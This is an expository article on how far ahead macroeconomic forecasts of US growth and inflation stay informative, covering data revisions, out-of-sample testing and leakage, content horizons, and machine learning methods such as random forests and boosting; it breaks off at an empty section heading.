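# Machine Learning and the Useful Horizon of Macroeconomic Forecasts

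## What do policymakers ask of an economic forecast, and how is one checked?

A macroeconomic forecast estimates what some economy-wide quantity, usually output growth, inflation or unemployment, will be at a later date. Central banks rely on such forecasts to set interest rates, as do finance ministries to draw up budgets, since tax receipts and benefit payments change with the economy. A forecast's origin is the date the forecaster makes it, and its horizon is the time between that date and the period it covers.

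Economic forecasts generally become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, and forecasters have a long history of missing recessions. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Nyman and Ormerod, 2016) reported that a random forest, a machine learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, provided some information about US growth three and six quarters ahead, and more than linear regression did. The value of such a result depends on how far ahead policymakers need to see and what counts as a fair test on past data.

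### How far ahead policy has to look

A change in interest rates usually takes 18 to 24 months to have its full effect, according to the Bank of Canada's *Understanding how monetary policy works* (2021). *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024) gives Bank of England staff estimates for the UK from 1997 to 2019. In these estimates, an unexpected rise of one percentage point lowered gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of the economy) by about 1 percent after twelve months and by about 1.3 percent at its low point, around two years after the rise. Unemployment peaked after about a year and a half.

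Wider surveys of the evidence find the same timing for output. Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues pooled 409 studies in *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom* and found that the average fall in output was largest after two years. *Empirical benchmarks for ESCB models* (Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2025) shows that the models European central banks use for policy analysis also put the largest fall at about two years.

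There is much less agreement about prices. The UK estimates have the price level at its lowest after one year. Havranek and Rusnak (2013) averaged 67 earlier studies and got 29 months, with a range of 25 to 50 months in developed economies, while Enzinger and colleagues put the low point at four to five years. The ECB's *Transmission mechanism of monetary policy* refers to "long, variable and uncertain time lags". The size of the effects is even less certain. Enzinger and colleagues argue that researchers prefer to publish large effects of the expected sign, and correcting for this cuts their estimate of the average peak fall in output from about 1 percent to about a quarter of a percent.

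Burr and Willems note that a central bank would act too late if it waited for output or inflation to move, so it responds to forecasts instead. If a rate change has most of its effect on output between one and two years later, the bank needs to forecast the economy four to eight quarters ahead. A finance ministry has a similar problem, because a budget takes months to prepare and then covers a whole year.

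The data a forecast starts from are also older than they look. In mid-August 2026, the latest US growth figure covered April to June. A rate-setter at a meeting that week would have wanted to know about growth from the third quarter of 2027 to the third quarter of 2028 (2027Q3 to 2028Q3).

### Growth figures and their revisions

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes quarterly growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. BEA computes it by raising the ratio of one quarter's GDP to the previous quarter's to the fourth power:

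growth at an annual rate = [(GDP this quarter / GDP last quarter)⁴ − 1] × 100

In BEA's worked example, real GDP rises from $10,493.1 billion to $10,597.1 billion, a ratio of 1.0099. That is growth of 1.0 percent over the quarter and 4.0 percent at an annual rate. Annualizing makes quarters easy to compare with years, but it also multiplies every quarterly fluctuation and forecast error by roughly four. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) reports first-quarter growth of 2.1 percent at an annual rate, which is 0.5 percent over the quarter.

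No single figure for a quarter's growth is final. As BEA (2026) explains, the advance estimate comes out about 30 days after the quarter ends, when much of the source data is still missing. The second and third estimates follow at about 60 and 90 days, and further changes arrive with an annual update each autumn and a comprehensive one roughly every five years. (The schedule can slip: after the government shutdown of 2025, BEA (2025) announced two estimates for 2025Q3 instead of three.) The figures for 2026, from the June release and from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), give an idea of the movement:

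| Quarter | Advance | Second | Third | After the September 2026 annual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026Q1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2026Q2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 (same release as the third estimate) |
| 2026Q3 | 3.4 | 4.3 | due December 23 | – |

*US real GDP growth, percent at an annual rate.*

Such changes are common. From 1996 to 2022, the average revision, ignoring sign, was 0.6 percentage points from the advance to the third estimate and 1.2 to 1.3 points from the advance to the latest one, according to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023). Early figures correctly showed the direction of growth 95 percent of the time, and whether growth was above, near or below its trend about 78 percent of the time. BEA later reported that revisions between the advance and third estimates had more than halved since 2010–2014.

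Economists call the data as they stood on a given date a vintage. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2000) describes a collection of these "snapshots", one for each quarter, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains so that researchers can reconstruct what data a forecaster had. In a test, the choice of vintage determines both the inputs to the forecast and the outcome that researchers score it against. Nyman and Ormerod scored their forecasts against the third estimate because they reasoned that policymakers generally rely on it to judge the current state of the economy. They also took most of their predictors from financial markets, because Treasury yields and share prices are not revised later.

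### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

The usual human benchmark for US forecasts is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. It is the oldest quarterly survey of macroeconomic forecasts in the United States (Philadelphia Fed, *Survey of Professional Forecasters*). The panel, mostly economists at banks, consultancies and universities, has averaged around 40 members under the Philadelphia Fed (*Surveys of Professionals*).

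The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* page puts the survey deadline about ten days after BEA's first estimate for the previous quarter, near the middle of the current quarter. A model that uses a full quarter of market data therefore has about half a quarter more data than the panel had, which gives it a small advantage in any comparison between them.

In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters gave quarterly forecasts for the current quarter and the next four. Their median growth forecasts were 2.5, 2.3, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2 percent. The last is for 2027Q3, the start of the four-to-eight-quarter window, and after that quarter the panel gives only annual averages. Nyman and Ormerod judge the survey's record on growth to be very poor even at three quarters ahead, and they hoped to improve on it.

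The same edition shows why anyone testing a forecast has to state which vintage of the data they used. The panel's forecast of 2.5 percent for 2026Q3 was 0.9 percentage points below the advance estimate and 1.8 points below the second estimate, published four weeks later.

### Testing a method on the past

Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a new method works, so researchers replay history. In an out-of-sample test they fit the model on one stretch of data and score it on periods that played no part in fitting or choosing it. The commonest design for macroeconomic data is the expanding window. Nyman and Ormerod's version for forecasts one quarter ahead went as follows:

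1. Fit the model on data from 1970Q2 to 1990Q1.
2. Use it to predict growth in 1990Q2, and store the prediction.
3. Add 1990Q2 to the data, fit the model again, and predict 1990Q3.
4. Carry on, one quarter at a time, until the model fitted through 2016Q1 predicts 2016Q2.

The procedure yields 105 predictions, each from a slightly longer history than the one before, much as a working forecaster would have produced them.

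The standard score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For each quarter, take the error *e*, the outcome minus the forecast. Square the errors, average them, and take the square root:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

An RMSE of 2 is hard to interpret by itself, because some periods are harder to forecast than others. Researchers therefore divide it by the RMSE of a simple benchmark over the same quarters. The usual benchmark is an autoregression (AR), a linear forecast from the variable's own recent values. A simpler one is the variable's long-run average. A ratio below one means the model was more accurate than the benchmark.

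Suppose that growth over four quarters is 2, 3, −2 and 1 percent, and that the benchmark forecast is a long-run average of 2 percent every time:

| Quarter | Outcome | Model forecast | Squared error | Benchmark forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 12 | | 18 |

The model's RMSE is √(12/4) = 1.73 and the benchmark's is √(18/4) = 2.12. The RMSE ratio is 1.73/2.12 = 0.82, so the model's typical error is 18 percent smaller. But all of that gain comes from the third quarter, when the model missed the slump by slightly less than the benchmark did. Without that quarter, the ratio is 1.22 and the benchmark is more accurate. Squaring gives large errors great weight, and in growth data the large errors cluster in recessions. Nyman and Ormerod's 105 quarters contain three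 recessions.

Nyman and Ormerod instead regressed actual growth on the predictions and reported the adjusted R-squared, roughly the share of the variation in growth that a straight-line function of the predictions accounts for. This score is more lenient than RMSE in one respect, since a forecaster who was exactly two points too high every quarter would get a perfect R-squared but an RMSE of 2.

### What the model may learn from

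A replay of history is a useful test of a model only if it avoids leakage, which is the use of information that a forecaster at the origin could not have had. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In the first, the training data contain outcomes that the model will later have to forecast. In the second, they contain revised figures where a forecaster at the time had only preliminary ones. Vintage data prevent the second form, while avoiding the first requires care with dates, especially at longer horizons.

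A model that forecasts *h* quarters ahead learns from pairs that match one quarter's predictors with growth *h* quarters later. A forecaster may train it only on pairs whose growth figure, and not just the predictors, was already public at the forecast origin.

Take a forecast of 2009Q1 made at the end of September 2007, six quarters ahead. With BEA's usual publication delay of about a month, the dates work out like this:

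| Predictors from | Growth in | First estimate out around | Status at the end of September 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005Q3 | 2007Q1 | end of April 2007 | may train the model |
| 2005Q4 | 2007Q2 | end of July 2007 | may train the model (last such pair) |
| 2006Q1 | 2007Q3 | end of October 2007 | off limits |
| 2006Q3 | 2008Q1 | end of April 2008 | off limits |
| 2007Q2 | 2008Q4 | end of January 2009 | off limits |
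| 2007Q3 | 2009Q1 | end of April 2009 | the forecast itself |

So the model may not be trained on growth in any quarter of 2008. Fitting it on everything up to the quarter before the target, which was nearly harmless one quarter ahead, would include the last two quarters of 2007 and all four of 2008. At this six-quarter horizon, that makes six outcomes the forecaster could not have known. At three quarters there would be three, and at one quarter just one, which the forecaster would lack only because BEA had not yet published it. Because the leak grows with the horizon, it can make a method appear to stay accurate at long horizons when it does not.

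This may be a problem for the 2016 result. Nyman and Ormerod write that their three-quarter forecasts used "the same sample periods" as the one-quarter forecasts, with older predictors, and that the six-quarter forecasts followed the same procedure. If this is literally true, the model behind their six-quarter forecast for 2009Q1 was trained on growth through 2008Q4, when output shrank at an annual rate of 6.34 percent. The forecast, of −2.63 percent, then could not have been made in 2007Q3, as they say it could. Their six-quarter forecasts also fall from 2.07 percent for 2008Q4 to −2.63 percent for 2009Q1, just when the 2008Q4 collapse would have entered the training data. This suggests that the model used later data but doesn't prove it, because the predictors also changed between the two forecasts and the paper may describe the code imprecisely.

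Researchers can also introduce hindsight through ex post tuning, which means choosing settings, variables or sample periods after seeing how they score on the test period. These settings include hyperparameters, which the user fixes before fitting a model, such as the number or depth of trees in a random forest. Nyman and Ormerod kept to the defaults, the values a software package applies when the user chooses none. They thought that trying other settings would very likely have improved their results, but that the exercise would no longer have resembled a real forecasting situation.

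## When does a forecast stop being informative?

Forecasting growth at its long-run average requires no knowledge of the current state of the economy, and the mean squared error of that forecast is the variance of growth. If a model's mean squared error is no smaller, its forecasts are useless, even if the test carefully excluded hindsight. Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, used the term "content horizon" for the point beyond which a model forecasts no better than the average.

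Galbraith's measure of content is the share of the squared error that the model removes:

content at horizon h = 1 − (mean squared error of the model / mean squared error of the long-run average)

The RMSE ratio of 0.82 in the earlier four-quarter example corresponds to content of 33 percent. A forecast with zero content is no more accurate than the average, and one with negative content is less accurate.

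A little algebra shows what an informative forecast has to do. For a forecast *f* that is right on average about an outcome *y*,

mean squared error = Var(y) − 2 Cov(y, f) + Var(f)

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, which is positive when forecast and outcome tend to be high together. The error is smaller than Var(y) only if the covariance is more than half the variance of the forecast. A forecast unrelated to the outcome fails, and so does one that points the right way but swings too widely. A forecaster who uses information efficiently shrinks the swings until the covariance equals Var(f), and the error is then Var(y) − Var(f). As information runs out, then, a good forecast flattens towards the average. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, give an example from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. The panel's 2016 forecasts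 of US inflation settled at about 2.3 percent at the longer horizons, and inflation over the study's test period had averaged 2.27 percent.

### How fast the information decays

The simplest autoregression, an AR(1), shows how quickly this can happen. It assumes that a fixed fraction φ of this quarter's gap between growth and its long-run average μ carries over into the next quarter, plus an unpredictable shock:

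growth next quarter − μ = φ × (growth this quarter − μ) + shock

Each further quarter multiplies the expected gap by φ again, so the best forecast *h* quarters ahead is μ plus φʰ times today's gap. Suppose φ is 0.35, average growth μ is 2.5 percent, and growth this quarter is 6.5 percent. The forecast is then 3.9 percent for the next quarter, 3.0 percent for the one after, and 2.6 percent four quarters ahead.

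Variance depends on squared gaps, so the predictable share of the variance is φʰ squared:

content at horizon h = φ²ʰ

| φ | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| 0.42 | 18 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 66 | 53 | 43 | 19 |

*Share of the variance that an AR(1) forecast can predict, percent.*

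The middle row uses the value that Breitung and Knüppel estimated for US GDP growth from 1996 to 2016. With either of the lower values, a forecast is hardly informative after two quarters. The bottom row represents a slow-moving series, for which a forecast is still somewhat informative two years ahead.

An AR(1) forecast in theory contains some information at every horizon, but the forecaster has to estimate φ and μ from limited data, and the estimation errors soon outweigh the little that is predictable. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a series with a φ of 0.42 and forecast it with coefficients estimated from an initial 100 observations. Over 50 test quarters, the mean squared error was 0.88 times the variance at one quarter ahead, 1.03 at two and 1.07 at four. At two quarters, the forecasts were less accurate than predicting the series' average, whereas forecasts using the true coefficients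 would have had 3 percent less error than the average.

Much also depends on how one measures growth. Year-on-year growth is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and at short horizons some of those quarters are already over. If a forecaster knows growth up to and including the current quarter, and φ is 0.35, the predictable shares work out as follows:

| Target | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
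|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the quarter | 12 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Growth over the four quarters ending then | 87 | 63 | 34 | 4 |

*Predictable share of the variance, percent, for the same series and the same forecaster.*

The higher figures come from quarters that have already happened, not from extra foresight. At two quarters ahead, half of the year being forecast is over, and once all four quarters lie in the future, the share drops to 4 percent. This helps explain why published horizons differ so much. According to Breitung and Knüppel, earlier research found quarterly growth barely predictable beyond one quarter, year-on-year growth predictable for about four quarters, and annual growth for up to six. A finance ministry may find a forecast of the whole year useful, but completed quarters don't help a central bank that wants to know about conditions after its decision takes effect.

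### Testing where the information ends

The information content of a real forecast at each horizon is estimated from a limited number of quarters, so a small positive value may be due to chance. Breitung and Knüppel devised tests of the hypothesis that a forecast is uninformative. The tests use only the forecasts and the outcomes, so they work for surveys as well as models. The researcher applies a test at successively longer horizons until it no longer detects information, and takes the last horizon at which it did as the limit.

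The 2018 paper uses two kinds of test. The first compares the mean squared error of the forecasts with the variance of the outcomes over the test period. The usual critical values of the standard test for equal forecast accuracy, which Diebold and Mariano introduced in 1995, are wrong for this comparison because an uninformative forecast is nearly the same as the average. In a simulation with 50 forecasts that were informative one quarter ahead, the standard test detected the information 12 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the corrected version. The second kind of test regresses the outcomes on the forecasts, and a forecast is considered informative if the slope is reliably above zero. Forecasts that are biased or swing too widely can pass this test more easily, because the regression corrects for both problems.

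The published version of *How far can we forecast?* (2021) instead groups the tests by benchmark. One class again uses the variance over the test period, which amounts to comparing the forecasts with that period's average. This is slightly unfair to the forecasts, because a forecaster could not have known that average in advance. The other class uses the recursive mean, the average of the data up to each forecast origin, which a forecaster could have calculated at the time. Researchers can run either comparison as a simple regression.

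Breitung and Knüppel applied the 2018 tests to the average forecasts of the Consensus Economics panels for the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada, France and the euro area. They scored the forecasts against the second vintage of the data. The forecasts reach six quarters ahead, and the full sample has 79 quarters, from 1996Q3 to 2016Q1. The panels usually reply in the first half of the last month of a quarter.

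| Variable | US, error test | US, regression test | Median, error test | Median, regression test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, quarterly | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Consumer price inflation, year on year | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Private consumption growth, quarterly | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Longest informative horizon in quarters, after Breitung and Knüppel. The medians are across the economies with data.*

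On average, professional forecasters could predict GDP growth about two quarters ahead. For most economies, the limit was one to three quarters. Italy's was five quarters on the regression test but only one on the error test, and France's was four and two.

Inflation forecasts seem to stay informative for longer, up to three quarters ahead, mostly because they are forecasts of year-on-year rates. The rate two quarters ahead includes the previous quarter and the current one. The rate three quarters ahead still includes the current quarter, for which the panel has at least one month of price data. Breitung and Knüppel therefore expected a horizon of at least three quarters even from forecasters with no insight into future quarters, and they took the result as a sign of "substantial difficulties" in forecasting inflation.

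Their results for Japan show how new information can lengthen a horizon. They had shortened the Japanese sample to leave out large changes in value-added tax, which governments usually announce well in advance. When they put those quarters back, the inflation forecasts were informative at all six quarters. The forecasters knew the date of a future price rise, which they could not have learned from past inflation.

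These tests can also miss weak information. In the simulation with a φ of 0.42 and 50 forecasts, the regression test detected information at one quarter in 88 percent of trials but at two quarters in only 20 percent. A measured horizon of two quarters means that the tests detected no information beyond that point in a sample of this size. It also applies only to the forecasts tested, as the authors point out, since a method that uses better information might stay informative at longer horizons.

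### Different variables, very different horizons

Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, investigated that possibility by looking for the longest horizon at which any of several standard methods was still informative. Using US and Canadian data from 1969 to early 2004, they tested autoregressions, factor models that condense as many as 229 economic series into at most four summary variables, and combinations of the two. They fitted the models to the first half of the sample and made out-of-sample forecasts for the second. The table gives the longest horizon at which the best method still had content of at least 5 percent.

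| Variable | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth, quarterly | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |
| Industrial production growth, monthly | 1 month | – |
| Growth in real disposable income | 0 months | 16+ quarters |
| Consumer price inflation over 12 months | 36+ months | 36+ months |
| Three-month real interest rate | 28 months | 36+ months |
| Trade balance as a share of GDP | 16+ quarters | 16+ quarters |
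| Government balance as a share of GDP | 16+ quarters | 7 quarters |

*Content horizons at the 5 percent level, after Galbraith and Tkacz. A plus sign marks the longest horizon they tried.*

For growth, the choice of threshold makes little difference. The US horizon falls to zero with a 10 percent threshold and rises to two quarters with a 2 percent threshold. These results agree well with the Consensus Economics panels, although the methods, period and test all differ. The Canadian income figure looks odd, since the theoretical formula for an autoregression gives three quarters. Neither study covers unemployment. The unemployment rate moves slowly, so its level probably behaves more like the bottom row of the AR(1) table than like GDP growth, and its quarterly change is probably harder to predict.

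The inflation results are harder to reconcile, with a horizon of more than three years in one study and three quarters in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from the sample. Inflation was high in the 1970s and much lower in the 1990s, so a model can beat the average over both periods by using the average for the current one. Suppose that inflation averages 7 percent in one era and 3 percent in the next, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each. The variance around the overall average of 5 percent is 8, of which 4 comes from the difference between the eras. Forecasting the current era's average therefore halves the mean squared error at every horizon within the era, without predicting any of the rises or falls. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that a shifting average may have lengthened their horizons in this way. They add that the horizon is very short for changes in inflation, as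 opposed to its level.

Evidence from the European Central Bank fits the shorter estimate. Conrad, Enders and Müller (2025), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*, found that the bank's inflation forecasts were unbiased and used information efficiently, but contained little information beyond three quarters. SUERF's *The limits of the ECB's inflation projections* puts the limit at one year. Policy itself may be one reason the limit is so short. If a central bank responds to every foreseeable rise in inflation and prevents it, only the unforeseeable movements remain in the data. In Conrad and colleagues' economic model, forecasts contain less information when people look ahead, because policy then keeps inflation closer to its target. A short content horizon for inflation can therefore partly result from good policy, and it could lengthen if policy became less effective.

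Researchers often publish forecasts for horizons well beyond these limits. Galbraith and Tkacz examined about eighty published studies of several variables. Among those that forecast US GDP, the median study went out to eight quarters and the longest to forty. They contrast this with weather forecasters, who usually give the public daily temperature forecasts only about a week ahead.

### The professional forecasters' record on US growth

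Nyman and Ormerod scored the SPF panel's mean forecasts in the same way as their own, by adjusted R-squared:

| Period | Growth data | 1 quarter ahead | 3 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970Q2–2016Q2 | third estimate | 0.289 | 0.050 |
| 1970Q2–2016Q2 | latest estimate | 0.237 | 0.040 |
| 1990Q2–2016Q2 | third estimate | 0.230 | 0.009 |
| 1990Q2–2016Q2 | latest estimate | 0.181 | −0.005 |

The adjustment to R² subtracts a little for each variable in the regression, so a forecast with no explanatory power can score just below zero. Since 1990, the panel's forecasts have explained nearly a quarter of the variation in growth one quarter ahead and almost none of it three quarters ahead.

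Nyman and Ormerod also report, as further evidence of a poor record, that the mean forecast three quarters ahead was never negative between 1970 and 2016, despite several recessions. But a panel with so little information should almost never forecast negative growth. Their regressions imply that quarterly growth after 1990 had a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. An efficient forecast that can explain only 2 percent of the variance should have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. If its average were 2.5 percent, it would have to fall by more than seven standard deviations to go below zero. The panel missed the recessions because it lacked information about them, and making bolder forecasts would not have helped.

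Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, reached a similar conclusion by splitting forecast errors into systematic mistakes and a lack of information. The SPF forecasts of growth and inflation showed no sign of systematic mistakes. They were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one, and Pohle attributed the entire drop to a loss of resolution, the ability to tell in advance which quarters will be strong and which weak.

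The record looks better in some samples. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (2022) regresses US growth on the SPF forecast and a machine learning forecast over 46 quarters. The R-squared was 0.53 at one quarter, 0.41 at three and 0.27 at four, and beyond one quarter only the SPF forecast was statistically significant. Its slope at three quarters was about 3, so the forecasters had the direction right but moved their forecasts only about a third as far as they should have. Nobody could have known that slope at the time, and a few extreme quarters can produce most of the fit in a sample this small. At five quarters the R-squared was 0.03, so even in this sample the forecasts contained almost no information about growth in the period when a rate change has its main effect.

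### Is growth unpredictable by nature?

Sixteen years before one of them co-wrote the random forest paper, Ormerod and Mounfield (2000) argued in *Random Matrix Theory and the Failure of Macro-economic Forecasts* that no method could do much better. They used a technique that physicists had applied to share prices to separate real correlations from those that arise by chance.

They began with a table whose first column is the growth series, whose second is the same series one period earlier, and so on back to twelve years, about the length of the longest business cycles. They then calculated the correlations between all the columns. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix measure how much of the variation the columns share. If past growth had no linear relation to later growth, all the eigenvalues would equal one in an infinitely long sample. In a finite sample, chance correlations spread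 them out over a range that theory predicts:

λ = σ² (1 ± 1/√Q)²

Here σ² is the variance of the entries, which is set to one, and Q is the number of rows divided by the number of columns. For annual data with 112 rows and 13 columns, the range is 0.435 to 1.797. The formula is exact only for very large tables, so the range was also checked by simulation. Eigenvalues from 5,000 tables of random numbers ran from 0.329 to 2.005. An eigenvalue above that range points to real information.

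| Data | Range for random numbers | Largest eigenvalues found |
|---|---|---|
| US annual growth, 1871–1994 | 0.329–2.005 | 2.174 and 2.051 |
| UK annual growth, 1871–1994 | 0.329–2.005 | 2.181 and 2.055 |
| US quarterly growth, 1947–1999 | 0.154–2.541 | 3.32 and 3.16 |
| UK quarterly growth, 1955–1999 | 0.118–2.551 | 2.551 |
| Annual sunspot numbers | 0.329–2.005 | 5.391 and 4.126 |

Ormerod and Mounfield analyzed annual growth data for 17 countries. In 15 of them, every eigenvalue lay within the range expected for random numbers. Sunspot data, which scientists can predict with some accuracy, had eigenvalues far outside that range. Ormerod and Mounfield concluded that growth data contain little genuine information, and that no economic theory or statistical technique could substantially improve the forecasts.

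That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The US quarterly figures are clearly outside the random range, which the authors acknowledge implies some predictability. The eigenvalues also do not give a content horizon, because they pool the correlations at all lags. A strong link between neighbouring quarters can raise them, and so can a weaker link spread over several years.

More importantly, the test detects only linear relations, and a series without them can still be predictable. For example, if each value *x* is followed by 4*x*(1 − *x*), a series that starts at 0.3 continues with 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 and so on. Over a long run, the correlation between any value and later ones is zero, so the eigenvalues would look like those of random numbers. Yet anyone who knows the rule can calculate the next value exactly. Nothing suggests that GDP follows a rule like this, but the test cannot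 rule out that nonlinear methods such as random forests could forecast GDP where linear ones fail.

The method also uses no variable except growth itself. Breitung and Knüppel describe a simple case in which another random variable affects the outcome one period later. The outcome's own past is then useless for forecasting, but anyone who observes the other variable can make an informative forecast. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) treats the set of informative horizons as a property of the series and the available data together, so the set changes when the forecaster has more information. Nyman and Ormerod used additional information of this kind in 2016, in the form of bond yields and share prices. The 2000 result is a good reason to expect little from past GDP alone, but it leaves open what other data might add.

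### Beating a rival is not the same as being informative

Papers on forecasting often report that a new model beats an older one by a margin that grows with the horizon. This doesn't by itself show that the new model can forecast usefully further ahead, because the margin also grows if the older model gets worse.

A model's advantage over a benchmark can grow with the horizon even when its forecasts contain no information. A common benchmark is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the latest value will persist. For an AR(1) series, its mean squared error at horizon h is 2(1 − φʰ) times the variance of the series, so it approaches twice the variance at long horizons. Suppose the new model predicts the long-run average every quarter, a forecast that by definition has no content. With a φ of 0.35, its RMSE is 12 percent lower than that of the no-change forecast at one quarter, 25 percent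 lower at two and 29 percent lower at four.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares a forecast that uses macroeconomic variables with one based on inflation alone. From 2020 to 2024, the macroeconomic forecast's average absolute errors were 29 to 42 percent smaller at horizons of 21 to 24 months, because the inflation-only forecast was far too high for 2023 and 2024. At 12 months, neither forecast predicted the surge of 2021–22, and the macroeconomic one stayed flat throughout it. From 2015 to 2019, the macroeconomic forecast was less accurate at all 24 monthly horizons. Avoiding the overshoot of 2023 and 2024 is a real gain for a forecaster, but it is not evidence that the model could predict inflation two years ahead.

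A model can also improve on its rivals without extending the horizon. Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith (2003) found in *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* that factor models made forecasts of output and investment growth more accurate at short horizons, but they found no evidence that the models lengthened the maximum horizon. Similarly, the SPF panel clearly outperforms autoregressive models in Pohle's comparison, although it lacks information beyond the current quarter.

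To show that a method is informative at a given horizon, a researcher has to compare its forecasts with the long-run average or show that they correlate reliably with outcomes. A lower RMSE than an autoregression's is enough only if the autoregression is at least as accurate as that average. For US growth three quarters ahead, the SPF's adjusted R-squared is only 0.009, so testing whether a method explains more than the SPF is nearly the same as testing whether it is informative. Nyman and Ormerod report that their random forest explains clearly more, so its forecasts must contain some information, provided that the test was free of leakage.

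## Why might flexible methods see further ahead than traditional ones?

Forecasts of US growth, whether from professional forecasters or the usual statistical models, contain little information beyond two quarters. Growth may be unpredictable beyond that point, or the standard models may allow for too few kinds of relationships. Most of these models are linear, so a one-point rise in a predictor changes the forecast by the same amount in a boom, a slump or a credit crunch. Machine learning methods do not require relationships to be linear.

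### The traditional models

An autoregression with several lags extends the AR(1) to the last few values of the variable:

growth next quarter = a + φ₁ × growth this quarter + φ₂ × growth last quarter + … + shock

An autoregression with four lags has five coefficients, which a forecaster can estimate fairly well from 250 quarters of data. Its weakness is that it uses only past growth.

A factor model adds information from other series. Many economic series rise and fall together, so a few weighted averages of them, the factors, can stand in for more than a hundred. The forecaster calculates the factors F and then runs an ordinary regression:

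growth h quarters ahead = c + lags of growth + β₁F₁ + β₂F₂ + … + error

In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) applied this model to 134 monthly US series. None of the other linear methods they tried for condensing the data did better on average.

A vector autoregression has one equation for each variable, and each equation includes lags of all the variables. Twenty variables with four lags need 81 coefficients per equation and 1,620 in total, and least squares would fit mostly noise. The Bayesian version starts from an assumption, typically that each series depends mainly on its own latest value, and departs from it only as far as the data justify. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, point out that when predictors are strongly correlated,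 as economic series are, one common form of shrinkage becomes equivalent to a factor model in large samples. Economists could therefore handle large numbers of predictors long before random forests became popular, and the newer methods mainly add nonlinearity.

### Trees, forests and networks

A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups and uses the average outcome of each group as its forecast. To make the first split, the algorithm tries every predictor *x* and every cutoff *c*, and keeps the pair with the smallest value of

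sum of (y − left average)² over quarters with x ≤ c, plus sum of (y − right average)² over quarters with x > c

The algorithm then splits each of the two groups in the same way, and continues until the groups are small. Many nonlinear models that economists used to design by hand have this structure, as Goulet Coulombe (2020) explains in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*. One example is a model in which inflation follows one pattern before the central bank adopts a target and another afterwards. But the algorithm chooses each split without regard to later ones, and a slightly different sample can produce a very different tree.

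A random forest reduces this instability by averaging. Nyman and Ormerod (2020), in *Understanding the Great Recession Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, describe the procedure:

1. From the N quarters of training data, draw N at random with replacement, so that some quarters appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Grow a tree on this sample, considering only a random selection of the predictors at each split (a third of them, by default).
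3. Repeat until there are B trees. The default in the software they used is 500.
4. Average the trees' forecasts: F(x) = (1/B) × [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_B(x)].

The random draws make the trees' errors less alike, so more of the errors cancel out in the average. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) shows that the forest's forecast is also a weighted average of past outcomes. A past quarter gets more weight the more often the trees group it with the quarter from which the forecaster is predicting.

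Gradient boosting adds small trees together instead of averaging large ones:

1. Start with the average outcome as the forecast for every quarter: F₀ = average of y.
2. Calculate the remaining errors: r = y − Fₘ₋₁(x).
3. Fit a small tree hₘ to these errors.
4. Add a fraction η of it to the forecast: Fₘ = Fₘ₋₁ + η × hₘ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Boosting misses real patterns if it takes too few steps and fits noise if it takes too many, so it depends more on its settings than a forest does. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) fixed its forest's settings in advance but used an automated search to choose η and the number of boosting steps.

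A neural network passes the predictors through one or more layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero. Without that function, the network would be equivalent to a linear regression. Even small networks have many parameters. Chi and colleagues considered one with 130 predictors and a single layer of eight units, which has 1,057 parameters for about 770 months of data. They rely on heavy shrinkage to keep such a network from fitting noise.

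### Iterated and direct forecasts

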